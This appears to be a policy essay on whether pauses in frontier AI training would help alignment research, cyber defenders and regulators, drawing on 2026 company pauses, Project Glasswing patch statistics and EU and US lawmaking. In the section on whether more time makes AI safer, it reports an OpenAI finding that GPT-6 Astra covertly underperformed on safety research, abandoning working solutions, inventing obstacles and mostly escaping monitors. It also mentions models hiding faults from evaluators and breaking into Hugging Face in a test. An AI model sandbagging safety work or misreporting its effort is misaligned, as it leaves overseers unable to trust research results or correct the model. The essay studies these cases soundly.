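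OpenAI lost about 25 days of some of its most important training to the two pauses it took alone, and it still had one of the strongest models in the world by November. In an August post that ABC News quoted, Altman wrote, "We believe the entire field will have to coordinate on shared safety standards," but he added that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime". A company can apparently pause alone for a few weeks and stay competitive, but it is unclear whether it could do so for six months.

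### Anthropic's six weeks

Anthropic chose to delay pretraining its next generation of models from November to January. In a passage that StanislavKrym reprints, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had decided to require "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time" before training them. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January.

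Stopping before anything goes wrong is better than stopping afterwards, but the passage on the delay includes no test that outsiders could use to tell whether Anthropic had met the higher standard. Anthropic had once pledged to pause training if its models' capabilities outran its ability to control them, but Axios reported that the company withdrew that pledge in February 2026. The delay was therefore voluntary, and the company can end it whenever it chooses.

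Anthropic also stopped general releases of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect requests for harmful help. This delayed some launches. The company continued to research better methods and to use its existing models internally.

As of early December the delay had weeks left to run, so it is too soon to say what Anthropic achieved with it. Constantin reports that the company has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That is an impressive number, though it is hard to judge without knowing how many of the issues were serious. Amodei announced the figure on 30 November, at most a month into the delay, so Anthropic had probably fixed many of the issues before the delay began. If so, a company can do much of its security work without a pause.

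Moving staff may matter more than the delay. In recent months Anthropic moved dozens of technical employees from its core capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards. More than 100 others are now following, including several of the most senior people in capabilities. A hundred people do about 12 person-years of work in six weeks. If they stay in their new jobs for a year, they will do 100 person-years of work, nearly all of it after pretraining has resumed.

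The transfers also slow the work these people leave behind, which Lifland did not count when estimating what the postponed pretraining run would achieve. If Anthropic lost a tenth of the people who develop better methods, those methods would improve about 6 percent more slowly by Tadepalli's equation, unless AI agents took over the missing people's work. The transferred staff will need time to learn about safety research, but they know how Anthropic trains its models, which should help them see where training goes wrong.

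Some readers wondered whether the delay was real. Archimedes, a commenter under StanislavKrym's post, suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and would have spent these weeks on later training anyway. Jacob Young replied that someone would blow the whistle if such a public statement were a cover for racing ahead. RogerDearnaley pointed to the staff transfers as a further sacrifice. The transfers are better evidence that the delay was real, because a company doesn't normally move its senior capabilities people to safety work between two training runs. Outside evaluators might eventually settle the question, since Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with some who have roughly the same access as employees.

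Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic's 14-day waiting period applies to capabilities research. Safety researchers could therefore work with the newest model for two weeks before capabilities researchers are allowed to use it. In that time they could run existing tests but would hardly be able to invent new ones.

Lifland also thinks companies would benefit from the practice. By keeping a new model out of its capabilities research for 14 days, a company would learn which teams need exceptions and how to check that everyone obeys, which would make the 60 to 90 days in Amodei's proposed law easier to manage.

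### Whether more time makes AI safer

OpenAI used its pauses largely for security and monitoring, where a company can usually make progress by adding engineers and computing power. Alignment is harder to advance this way. Many researchers hope that AI will do most of the alignment work, in which case a month's pause could produce far more progress than a month of human effort. Studies published since August only partly support this hope.

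*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, August 2026) reports the most encouraging result. AI agents working as alignment researchers at Anthropic reduced all ten kinds of failure they worked on, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), in small, openly available models. The agents' best methods did better than ideas from 28 experienced human researchers.

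Researchers could already measure all ten failures. An agent can try remedies day and night and keep whatever improves its score. Developers could probably fix many known faults this way during even a short pause. But Hubinger and Amodei worry most about a model that hides its faults, and a model that hides them well will get a good score. The agents also worked on small models, and the same remedies might not work on the largest ones.

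AI is also much worse at deciding which research is worth doing. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton gave models 92 pairs of safety research proposals and asked which was better. The best model agreed with the experts' choices 60 percent of the time, while the researchers estimated that a human would agree about 77 percent of the time. Even the 60 percent may be luck, since random guessing would score that high about one time in 25. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with three newer models, two scored close to chance and the third scored below it.

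Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, beat human experts at choosing AI research experiments in *TasteVal*. This doesn't prove that AI helps capabilities research more than safety research, because the two tests differ in several ways. Experiments in *TasteVal* soon produced results, whereas it may take years to learn whether a safety proposal was good. *TASTE* also measured only agreement with experts, who could be wrong about which proposals are good.

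If people must still choose the direction of research, AI can speed it up only so much. Suppose, for illustration, that half the work in alignment is human judgment and that AI does the other half ten times as fast. The work as a whole would then go about 1.8 times as fast, so a year-long pause would produce about 22 months' worth of research at the old speed. That is useful but far less than ten years' worth. Calendar time would still be valuable because the human half could not go any faster.

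An AI model doing research may also do poor safety work without telling anyone. OpenAI reported this about its GPT-6 Astra in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026). Staff had noticed the model abandoning solutions that worked and inventing obstacles. They then gave it matched coding tasks, some presented as safety research and others as capabilities research. It completed about 10 percent of the graded items in the safety version and about 16 percent in the capabilities version. At those rates, Astra would need about 16 days of safety work to finish what it could do in 10 days of capabilities work.

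Slow work would be tolerable during a long pause, but concealed failure is worse because a safety team might think it had tested an idea and found it useless when the model had hardly tried. OpenAI's monitors missed most of these cases. The company linked the drop to the model's ethical doubts and conceded that openly refusing many of the tasks, such as training models to evade monitors, would arguably have been right. That explanation is mildly reassuring about Astra's motives, but it doesn't help researchers tell whether the results are sound.

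OpenAI found almost no gap in the older GPT-5.6 Sol. In Astra, the gap grew during reinforcement learning, and the company could not find the exact cause. This weakens Bostrom's case for waiting to pause until AI can speed up safety research. A more capable model helps developers little if it doesn't do its best on the safety research they paused to do. Someone would need to solve this problem before such a pause or spend the first part of the pause solving it.

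How much time researchers expect to have also affects what they attempt. In December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, stopped treating a full explanation of how models work as its main aim and turned to safety work that can produce results within 18 months. Jack Lindsey explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* that a full explanation had proved very hard to achieve, while translating a model's internal activity into text was going better. Anthropic already uses such translations in its monitoring, although the team does not yet trust them as a main line of defence.

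This is probably partly a sign that extra time would achieve little, since the researchers had several years to work on full explanation and did not succeed. It probably also reflects how little time they expect to have, since a horizon of 18 months suggests that they don't expect much longer. A team that knew it had ten years might reasonably keep a few people on the harder problem.

If researchers choose projects to fit the time available, a pause is more useful when they know its length in advance. A team could begin a two-year project if a two-year slowdown were announced at the start, but if the same slowdown came as eight three-month extensions, the team might spend it on eight small projects. The pauses of 2026 were short, and nobody outside the companies knew beforehand how long they would last, which made them much better suited to repairs than to research.

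### Who would be there to use the time

Anthropic is moving capabilities staff to safety work while continuing its capabilities research. Moving staff is part of what Irving, a former safety researcher at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, wants from a company that pauses alone. He thinks a temporary pause would also let the company use training methods that are safer but two to ten times slower, which would reduce the danger even if alignment researchers discovered nothing new in the meantime.

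How much the extra staff would add is uncertain. Irving himself thinks that adding safety researchers at the big companies already brings diminishing returns, and that some of them would do more good in government or at independent non-profits. If he is right, it might be better for Anthropic to lend some of the extra staff to the outside evaluators.

Alexander objects to stopping alone partly because it would mean losing such people. *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his description of the position he opposes, which is that safety-minded employees should quit "regardless of whether they're in capabilities or alignment roles" and safety-minded companies should stop whether or not the race continues without them. Alexander fears that if a worldwide pause then fails to happen, the companies building the most dangerous systems will no longer have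 the most careful people. Those companies might still gain a few months at the end, but they would have fewer people who knew how to use the time.

This is a strong argument against having every alignment researcher resign, but a weak one against Irving's plan, in which nobody has to leave. The two men differ more about timing, since Alexander would wait for the last moment and Irving would have a company stop now.

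In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik (2026), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects that Alexander's fallback requires the careful companies to build powerful AI as fast as they can, which in practice is "basically the exact same thing" as trying to win the race. He is right that a company can gain a lead only by going fast, and its rivals may speed up in response. Alexander answered that he would still prefer a mutual pause (quoted in Pace, 2026, *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*).

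OpenAI's experience is evidence against leaving all preparation until a pause begins. OpenAI twice had to stop in a hurry, and both times it spent much of the pause securing its own systems. If a company with a three-month lead needs the first month to make its research systems safe enough to study a dangerous model, it loses a third of its lead before the alignment work begins. It could start that work on the first day if it had already done the security work, reassigned staff and given them time to learn their new jobs.

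## Whether cyber defenders can use a head start

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a few dozen organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and withheld it from everyone else. Anthropic, some of the defenders and outside analysts have since published counts of the flaws. These counts are the best data on any kind of catch-up work, and they suggest that defenders do use a head start but fix flaws much more slowly than AI finds them.

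### From a flaw to an installed fix

Several people have to act before a software flaw stops being dangerous. Someone finds the flaw, and someone checks that it is real and reports it to the maintainers, the people who look after that software. The maintainers write and release a fix, known as a patch. Then everyone who runs the software has to install it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the usual convention is for finders to publish a flaw 90 days after discovering it or, if a patch comes out within those 90 days, about 45 days after the patch.

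Installing a patch is usually the slowest step because thousands of organisations have to do it separately. Each must find the computers that run the software, check that the patch doesn't break anything else, and perhaps shut a system down to apply it. Geller (2026) points out in *‘What the hell is going on?’* that many also depend on ageing systems not designed for today's threats. Browsers that update themselves avoid most of this trouble, as do online services, which their owners can fix for every customer at once.

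Anthropic reported in May that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. That figure probably understates the delay, because most of the flaws were still unpatched and can't have been included. Organisations also take months to install patches. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Moody's, the credit-rating company, found that organisations took a median of 107 days to patch a flaw, or 87 days if attackers were already using it.

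Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches gives a shorter median of 43 days for flaws that the US government lists as under attack. But the median was 32 days a year earlier, and the share of these flaws that organisations had fully fixed fell from 38 to 26 percent, according to CyberScoop. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* reports that the typical organisation had about 50 percent more critical flaws to deal with than the year before. Verizon's figures cover 2025, so defenders were falling behind before Mythos Preview arrived.

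### What makes the buffer longer

The policy researcher Helen Toner set out the idea of an adaptation buffer in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). The buffer is the time between when an AI ability first appears at the frontier and when it becomes widely available. During that time, people know what criminals will soon be able to do with AI and can prepare for it. Toner argued against trying to keep dangerous abilities out of the wrong hands permanently, because a ban would have to become more and more intrusive as the computing power needed falls. The first model with an ability may need a world-class computing cluster, but a couple of years later a gaming chip in a laptop is often enough.

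Toner gives two ways to lengthen the buffer, neither of which requires anyone to stop training. Developers can delay when an ability becomes widely available, and forecasters can predict it sooner so that defenders start earlier.

Suppose a company builds a strong hacking model in January and a free equivalent appears in July, giving defenders a six-month head start. If the company had first paused for a year and its imitators had stayed six months behind, both models would have arrived a year later and the head start would still be six months. If the company paused just after January, its imitators could continue and the free version might still appear in July. The head start grows only if something holds the imitators back. A pause that included them, better security against theft, or a government that delayed the free release would do this. Keeping the original model private may also help,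 because imitators would have less to copy.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in July 2026 that the best freely downloadable models were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier at hacking, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts the gap near the top of AISI's July range.

Even a seven-month buffer leaves defenders little time. Writing a patch takes two weeks, and it takes another 107 days for half of all organisations to install it. That is four months in total, not counting the time needed to check and report the flaw. If a flaw were found on the first day, half of the organisations would therefore be protected by about the time AISI's shortest buffer ran out. If it were found in the fourth month, even the longest buffer would barely give half of them time to install the patch. Another three months of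 buffer would protect many of the organisations that now patch too late.

### Seven months of Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced its early-access programme, Project Glasswing, on 7 April with partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation (Anthropic, 2026). About 50 organisations took part at first, and the company invited about 150 more in June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

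Within about a month, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in a single version of its Firefox browser. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, included more than five times as many patches as usual in one release. Outsiders can't tell how many of the 10,000 flaws remain, but companies with paid staff and control of their own code seem to have used the time well. Some of Anthropic's business customers did so without Mythos Preview, using a model already on the market to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

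Open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain, has fared worse. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself and keeps a public dashboard of the results. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded the dashboard's figures in May, and Anthropic (2026) last updated them on 2 November.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
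|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Maintainers patched about 100 of these flaws a month between May and November, while Anthropic reported about 650 a month. The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled from 6 to 12 percent, but the number of unpatched flaws tripled. At 100 a month, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the backlog. That forecast is too pessimistic, because 3,225 of the reports went out without an independent check and some of those flaws won't be real. Many reports were also too recent for anyone to expect a patch.

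*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, counts only 217 fixes, with 15 added since early September. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that VulnCheck counted the flaws that Anthropic's public ledger marks as fixed, while Anthropic's 629 includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a patch, whether or not they replied to the report. The larger number is a better measure of the maintainers' work, though Anthropic warns that many users may not have installed the patches.

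VulnCheck's claim about the burden on volunteers is better supported. By early November, the maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had published 34 reports from Anthropic. He rejected 19, judged six to be real but minor, and had nine left to assess. Security firms had confirmed 94 percent of the findings they checked for Anthropic, so curl may be an exception, or the reports the firms didn't check may be much less accurate. Either way, a maintainer can spend hours finding out that a report is worthless. In May, several maintainers had asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly because they needed time to design patches.

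Cornelißen runs a much smaller AI scanning service, which checks every finding before reporting it. It has reported 120 flaws to 15 projects, and 80 percent of them now have fixes. He has a stake in the comparison, and 120 flaws are far easier to handle than 5,000. Still, his results suggest that maintainers can keep up when someone else checks the findings first.

The head start was over by November, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Anyone can now download the model and remove its safeguards. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) finds it about equal to the June 2026 Mythos model on three simulated networks. If the June model is at least as good as Mythos Preview, then a model about as capable as Mythos Preview became freely available within about seven months of the start of Project Glasswing. By then maintainers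 had patched about one in eight of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Breaking into a simulated network isn't quite the same skill as finding flaws in code, so the two models may be less alike than this test suggests. But Hammond's fear that the buffer for Mythos was too short looks justified for open-source software.

### How soon attackers arrive

Attackers are much quicker than the people installing patches. Pogorelec (2026), in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*, reports that the security company Rapid7 tracked 43 serious flaws that attackers began to use in the third quarter of 2026. The attacks came an average of three days after a flaw was published, and 71 percent of the exploitation occurred within a week. An organisation that takes 43 days to install a patch could be exposed for about 40 days.

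Heaton (2026), in *The vulnerability that gets you is nine months old*, reaches a very different figure. He studied 1,656 flaws on the US government's list and found a median of 272 days between publication and a confirmed attack. Nearly half took more than a year. Both sets of figures can be right, because Rapid7 looked only at flaws that attackers had newly taken up, whereas the government's list includes many old ones, and officials may confirm an attack long after it happens. Some new flaws need a patch within days, and many old ones stay dangerous because people never installed the patch.

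Attackers exploited about 13 percent of the flaws in Heaton's data on or before the day the flaws were published. Quick patching hardly helps against these attacks, because the attackers knew about the flaws at least as early as the public did. Early access to a model like Mythos Preview helps most with such flaws, because it lets maintainers find and patch them before anyone else knows about them.

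Defenders also don't have to fix every flaw. *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common* (Tsarfaty and Begam, 2026) finds that real attacks concentrate on a small set. VulnCheck knows of attacks on only two of the 442 published flaws it credits to Anthropic, and takes this as a sign of hype. It might equally be a sign of success, because attackers get little use from a flaw that most people have already patched.

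Rapid7 says that a surge in AI-driven attacks "hasn't materialized" and that AI played a functional role in only 8 percent of the threat reports it tracked. That is good news about defenders' buffer so far, but the reports cover July to September, before anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro.

### The outages of November 2026

Patching in a hurry can break the systems defenders want to protect. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that several large computer systems failed within a week in November 2026. Microsoft's email and office services went down on the 11th. On the 13th, a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights across the United States for more than four hours, the longest such stop in 25 years. JPMorgan Chase had trouble processing payments on the 16th. The next day, some Apple services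 failed and the National Security Agency (NSA) lost an internal network for classified information.

Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, blamed the NSA's outage on patching. AI had recently helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used by websites worldwide, and an October alert set off a rush to fix them. Clayton told Fox News that some systems did "not come back up" as expected afterwards. The NSA mentioned only routine maintenance.

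The other outages are weaker evidence. The government and the companies say they have no evidence that the outages were linked or caused by a cyberattack. Microsoft traced its failure partly to a defect in a network fix that it had begun installing over the summer. It said that AI was not the cause, but didn't say what the fix was for. McAfee (2026), in *Cyber expert's ominous 'world is ending' answer on outages spooks Washington*, relays a report, based on three anonymous sources, that Wall Street executives and the NSA had privately blamed the outages on attempts to fix weaknesses found by AI, an explanation the companies haven't given publicly.

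Clayton expects more outages as companies and agencies modernise old systems, according to Slashdot's *US Intelligence Chief Predicts More Tech Outages As Systems Undergo Upgrades* (2026). Former security officials also warn that pressure to fix flaws quickly makes downtime more likely, DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems*. With more time, an organisation could test each patch on a spare system first. The number of flaws patched doesn't measure this benefit, because a rushed patch and a well-tested one count the same.

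### Known flaws and stronger models

Patching a known flaw is a one-off task, but each stronger model finds flaws that earlier ones missed. Mozilla had already searched Firefox with an older Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, but this had not made it safe. Two browser versions later, Mozilla found more than ten times as many flaws with Mythos Preview.

The defenses of whole networks become outdated in the same way. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a better defended network, in which the testers had not planted a way in. With their safeguards switched off, both Astra models broke into it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. A company that had strengthened its network just enough to keep out Sol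 would have had to strengthen it again within months.

For this kind of work a pause in training does something that a delayed release can't. If no stronger model appears for a year, defenders face only the flaws that existing models can find, and they might eventually run out of them. VulnCheck's counts hint at this. Between September and November the number of duplicates on Anthropic's ledger, meaning flaws that someone else had already found, rose from 2 to 1,670. When several searchers keep finding the same flaws, there may not be so many left at that level of skill. (Anthropic updates the ledger in batches, so part of the jump may only be bookkeeping.)

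A year would still be too short at the present speed. On top of the reported flaws without a known patch, Anthropic had at least 28,000 possible flaws in November that nobody had yet reviewed or reported. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) identifies human checking as the bottleneck. A pause would give the checkers more time but would not increase their number. Companies and governments could pay for more checkers and maintainers without a pause, but the money would achieve more if no stronger models were arriving in the meantime.

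A pause could also hurt defenders. Justin Cappos, a security researcher at New York University, says AI is "not quite as good" at fixing flaws as at exploiting them. If the next generation of models would be equally good at both, a pause would delay the tool maintainers need most.

### Outside software

Computer security is close to the best case for a head start. Defenders know what they have to fix, one patch works on every copy of a program, and an administrator can install it remotely overnight. Organisations still take months to install patches, because someone has to decide to do it and accept the risk that something breaks.

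Most other institutions have no equivalent of a patch. For biological threats, Toner suggests measures such as stockpiles of protective equipment, drugs that work against many viruses, and better disease monitoring. Factories, laboratories and health services have to physically build these, which may take much longer than a buffer of 4 to 7 months. A court or school has to retrain its own staff even when another court or school has already worked out what to do.

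Other fields probably face the same shortage of people. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) uses "resilience" to mean a society's capacity to adapt, as distinct from any single adaptation. Trained maintainers add to that capacity because they can fix whatever flaws the next model finds, whereas a patch fixes only one. Governments that want to be ready for later models would therefore benefit from spending part of any extra time on hiring and training.

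Toner's argument covers misuse by people, not AI systems that escape human control. Defenders can use the time before criminals get hold of a model, but a model that acts against its developer's wishes can do harm as soon as the developer runs it. For example, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test.

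## Whether lawmakers and regulators would use the time

Administrators take months to install existing software patches, and lawmakers have to write their rules before anyone can apply them. The European Union's AI Act took more than three years to become law, and the US Congress has passed nothing comparable. How much a pause would help depends on why lawmakers are slow, because extra time would address only some of the causes.

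### Why rules come late

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, a government can easily change its course, but nobody yet knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, firms have invested in the technology, people have organised their lives around it, and changing it is slow and expensive. He gave the example of a British royal commission in the early 1900s, which thought the worst thing about cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads.

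Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, described a related difficulty, the pacing problem, in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011). He attributed it to the law as well as the technology. Many laws are written as if the thing they regulate will stay much the same, and legislatures, agencies and courts have become slower to adjust. This problem is separate from Collingridge's dilemma, which would exist even if a parliament could pass laws quickly. A parliament that knew exactly what to write would still face the pacing problem.

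Regulation can lag either because officials know too little or because their procedures are slow. Governments may also lack the staff to apply a rule, or may disagree about whether to have one.

Even people who wanted rules held back because they knew too little about the risks. In his June 2026 essay on policy, Amodei recalls that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic expected AI to become dangerous but did not know exactly how or how best to test for the dangers. A law written then might have created pointless paperwork and missed the most serious risks. Anthropic therefore supported transparency laws, which require developers to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. Lawmakers could use this information to write more precise rules later.

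A pause should help most with this cause. Existing models would keep spreading and become harder to control, as Collingridge described, but lawmakers would be learning from them while the next generation was still unbuilt and easy to restrict. Governments normally have either knowledge of a technology or easy control over it, and a pause would give them some of both. They would still know little about harms that only more capable models could cause.

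A pause would not speed up lawmaking or hiring, but it could give regulators time to prepare before a model that needs inspecting arrives. Suppose Congress needs 18 months to pass a law, a new agency needs another 12 to hire its inspectors, and a model that badly needs inspecting is 24 months away. The inspectors would be ready six months after the model arrived, but with a 12-month pause they would be ready six months before it.

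More time relieves a government's staff shortage only if the government pays people to join it. Amodei wants outside experts to test each powerful model for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. AI companies employ many of the people who can run these tests. A pause might give those employees less to do, though Anthropic is moving its researchers to its safety teams.

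Extra time is least likely to help when lawmakers have not acted because they disagree. Legislators who think AI already has too many rules may still think so after a year-long pause.

### The European Union's AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The draft sorted AI systems by what people use them for. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, and set strict duties for "high-risk" ones, such as deciding whom to hire. It had no specific rules for models without a single intended use, such as one that can write a poem, a computer program or a legal letter.

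The EU's AI Act had been in draft for 19 months when ChatGPT came out. The European Parliament added duties for developers of the underlying models in June 2023, negotiators agreed on a final text that December, and the Act came into force on 1 August 2024. Developers of new general-purpose models had to start complying a year later, 32 months after ChatGPT came out.

If every laboratory had followed the 2023 open letter, its six-month pause would have ended in September 2023. European lawmakers had started two years before the letter, but they still would not have caught up by then. They would not have agreed on a text, and its duties would have been almost two years from taking effect. The pause would have had some value, because the rules would have arrived when models were about six months less advanced.

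The longest delay, which had little to do with ChatGPT, affected most of the duties for high-risk systems. These were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them when it came into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

| Rule | Original start | Start after the amendment |
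|---|---|---|
| Duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on "nudification" apps | not in the 2024 Act | 2 December 2026 |

The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, mainly citing technical standards that were not ready and many member states' slowness in appointing the authorities that would enforce the rules. The Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust, for example, but leaves European standards bodies to work out how a company can show this. In 2023 the Commission asked them to finish by April 2025, and they missed the deadline. Without standards, each company would have had to guess what counted as compliance.

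The amendment was also part of a wider effort to cut red tape for European business, so the missing standards were probably not the only reason for it. But the official reasons were unfinished technical work and late appointments, and a pause in frontier training probably would not have helped with either. The standards writers were late even though their subject had changed fairly slowly. A program that sorts job applications, for example, raises much the same questions now as it did in 2021.

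The EU's AI Act took about 40 months to go from proposal to entry into force, and its main high-risk duties will start another 40 months after that. If Europe's experience is typical, a government that planned to pass an AI law during a pause would need to allow about as much time again to prepare the standards and the enforcers.

The nudification ban went much faster. It covers apps that make fake nude pictures of real people, as well as AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. The Commission's proposal of November 2025 did not include it. Around the New Year, users of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, posted large numbers of sexualised images of real people on the social network X. Lawmakers then wrote a ban into the amendment, and it began to apply within a year of the scandal, as the Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (December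 2026).

Hardly anyone defended the apps, the harm was easy to see, and a company selling one does not need a technical standard to know it must stop. Lawmakers do not need a pause to make a rule like this. Rules to prevent a loss of control of AI are much harder to make, because experts have no accepted test for the danger and politicians disagree about how serious it is.

### Hours, weeks and years in Washington

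The US government can act within hours when it already has the power. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an order at 5:21 pm on 12 June to cut off all foreign nationals from two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in America and Anthropic's own foreign employees. To be sure of obeying it, Anthropic switched off both models for every customer.

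The government partly relented after two weeks. By 27 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to trusted cyber defenders (Constantin, *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders*, 2026). On 30 June, the Commerce Department lifted the remaining restrictions after reviewing the national security concerns (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026). Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day (Xinhua, *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models*, 2026). Most customers therefore lost the models for about 19 days.

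Anthropic says the government's letter gave no specific details of the concern, which the company understood to be a method of getting round Fable 5's safeguards. The company reviewed a demonstration in which the method exposed a few minor, already known software flaws, and says other public models could find them too. Anthropic has a product to defend, but the government's quick change of mind makes its account easier to believe.

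During the 19 days, Anthropic worked with regulators to add a new classifier that blocks attempts to exploit software flaws, according to Kanchwala's *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5*. Officials can evidently settle a narrow question about one company's models within three weeks. But they had only stopped people from using the models, and Anthropic could still develop new ones. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, treats the order as an escalation in the use of export controls. The government was extending an old power to a problem it had no dedicated law for.

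Governments and companies can reach voluntary agreements within weeks. In late September, less than three weeks after Amodei called for a slowdown, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on "super intelligence". The companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" (2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

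The accord probably came so quickly because nobody had to agree to anything enforceable. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Given that preference, the administration would probably not have written binding rules even with another year. It may change its mind, since Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to turn the accord into regulation.

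The states have done more. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the frontier AI laws that California, New York and Illinois have passed, which cover transparency, safety plans and incident reporting. California's governor vetoed a stricter bill in September 2024, asked a group of experts for advice, and signed a milder bill a year later. The state made good use of that year without a pause in AI development, although the models improved greatly in the meantime.

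A federal law can take much longer. Amodei wrote in June that Congress may need several years to act, and that in that time AI could go "from an amusing toy to the full country of geniuses", his term for a data centre full of brilliant AIs. He thought even the welcome steps governments were taking were at least a year behind the technology.

### What Amodei wants Congress to do

In June, Amodei modelled his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration. A government agency, or private testers that the government authorises and inspects, would examine every AI model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. The government could block the release of any that posed an unacceptable risk of one of the four dangers he identified.

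Amodei went further in November. Under his proposal, companies would have to assess the risks each time they started training a new frontier model or using it internally, as Constantin reports, and the government could block a training run as well as a release. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post on the essay, says this comes close to requiring a licence to train, because an agency could stop a run even when no danger was imminent. Amodei also asks for a defined administrative process so that officials can't make these decisions arbitrarily or in secret, which is a reasonable request after the June order.

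His proposed law would also require the waiting period of 60 to 90 days, far longer than the 14 days Anthropic has imposed on itself. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) links the difference to pressure from investors to keep up with competitors. A law would ease that pressure, since every American competitor would have to wait too.

Congress could hardly pass anything in 90 days, or in the few months that Lifland thinks repeated waits would gain. A regulator that already existed could make much better use of the wait, because its inspectors would have 60 to 90 days with every new model before the developer could use it to build the next one. The Commerce Department reviewed and lifted its June order within 18 days, so three months might be enough for a broader examination if the agency had enough people. A single long pause would suit setting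 up such an agency, which could then use recurring waits for its inspections.

Few people outside Anthropic seem eager to pass this law. Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals have met with a "chilly reception". In an essay published the same day as Amodei's, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI also call for limits on how capable AI becomes, which developers would raise only as they prove their safeguards. But Parekh points out that the essay includes no role for government, no waiting period and no means of enforcement. The two companies disagree about who should have the power to stop them.

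Politicians also disagree about who should regulate. President Trump has signed an order to curtail state AI laws, whereas Amodei thinks any federal law should mainly set a minimum and leave states free to go further. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei and would let a federal law override state rules only on the specific points it covers. Better knowledge of AI would not resolve this disagreement, because it is about power.

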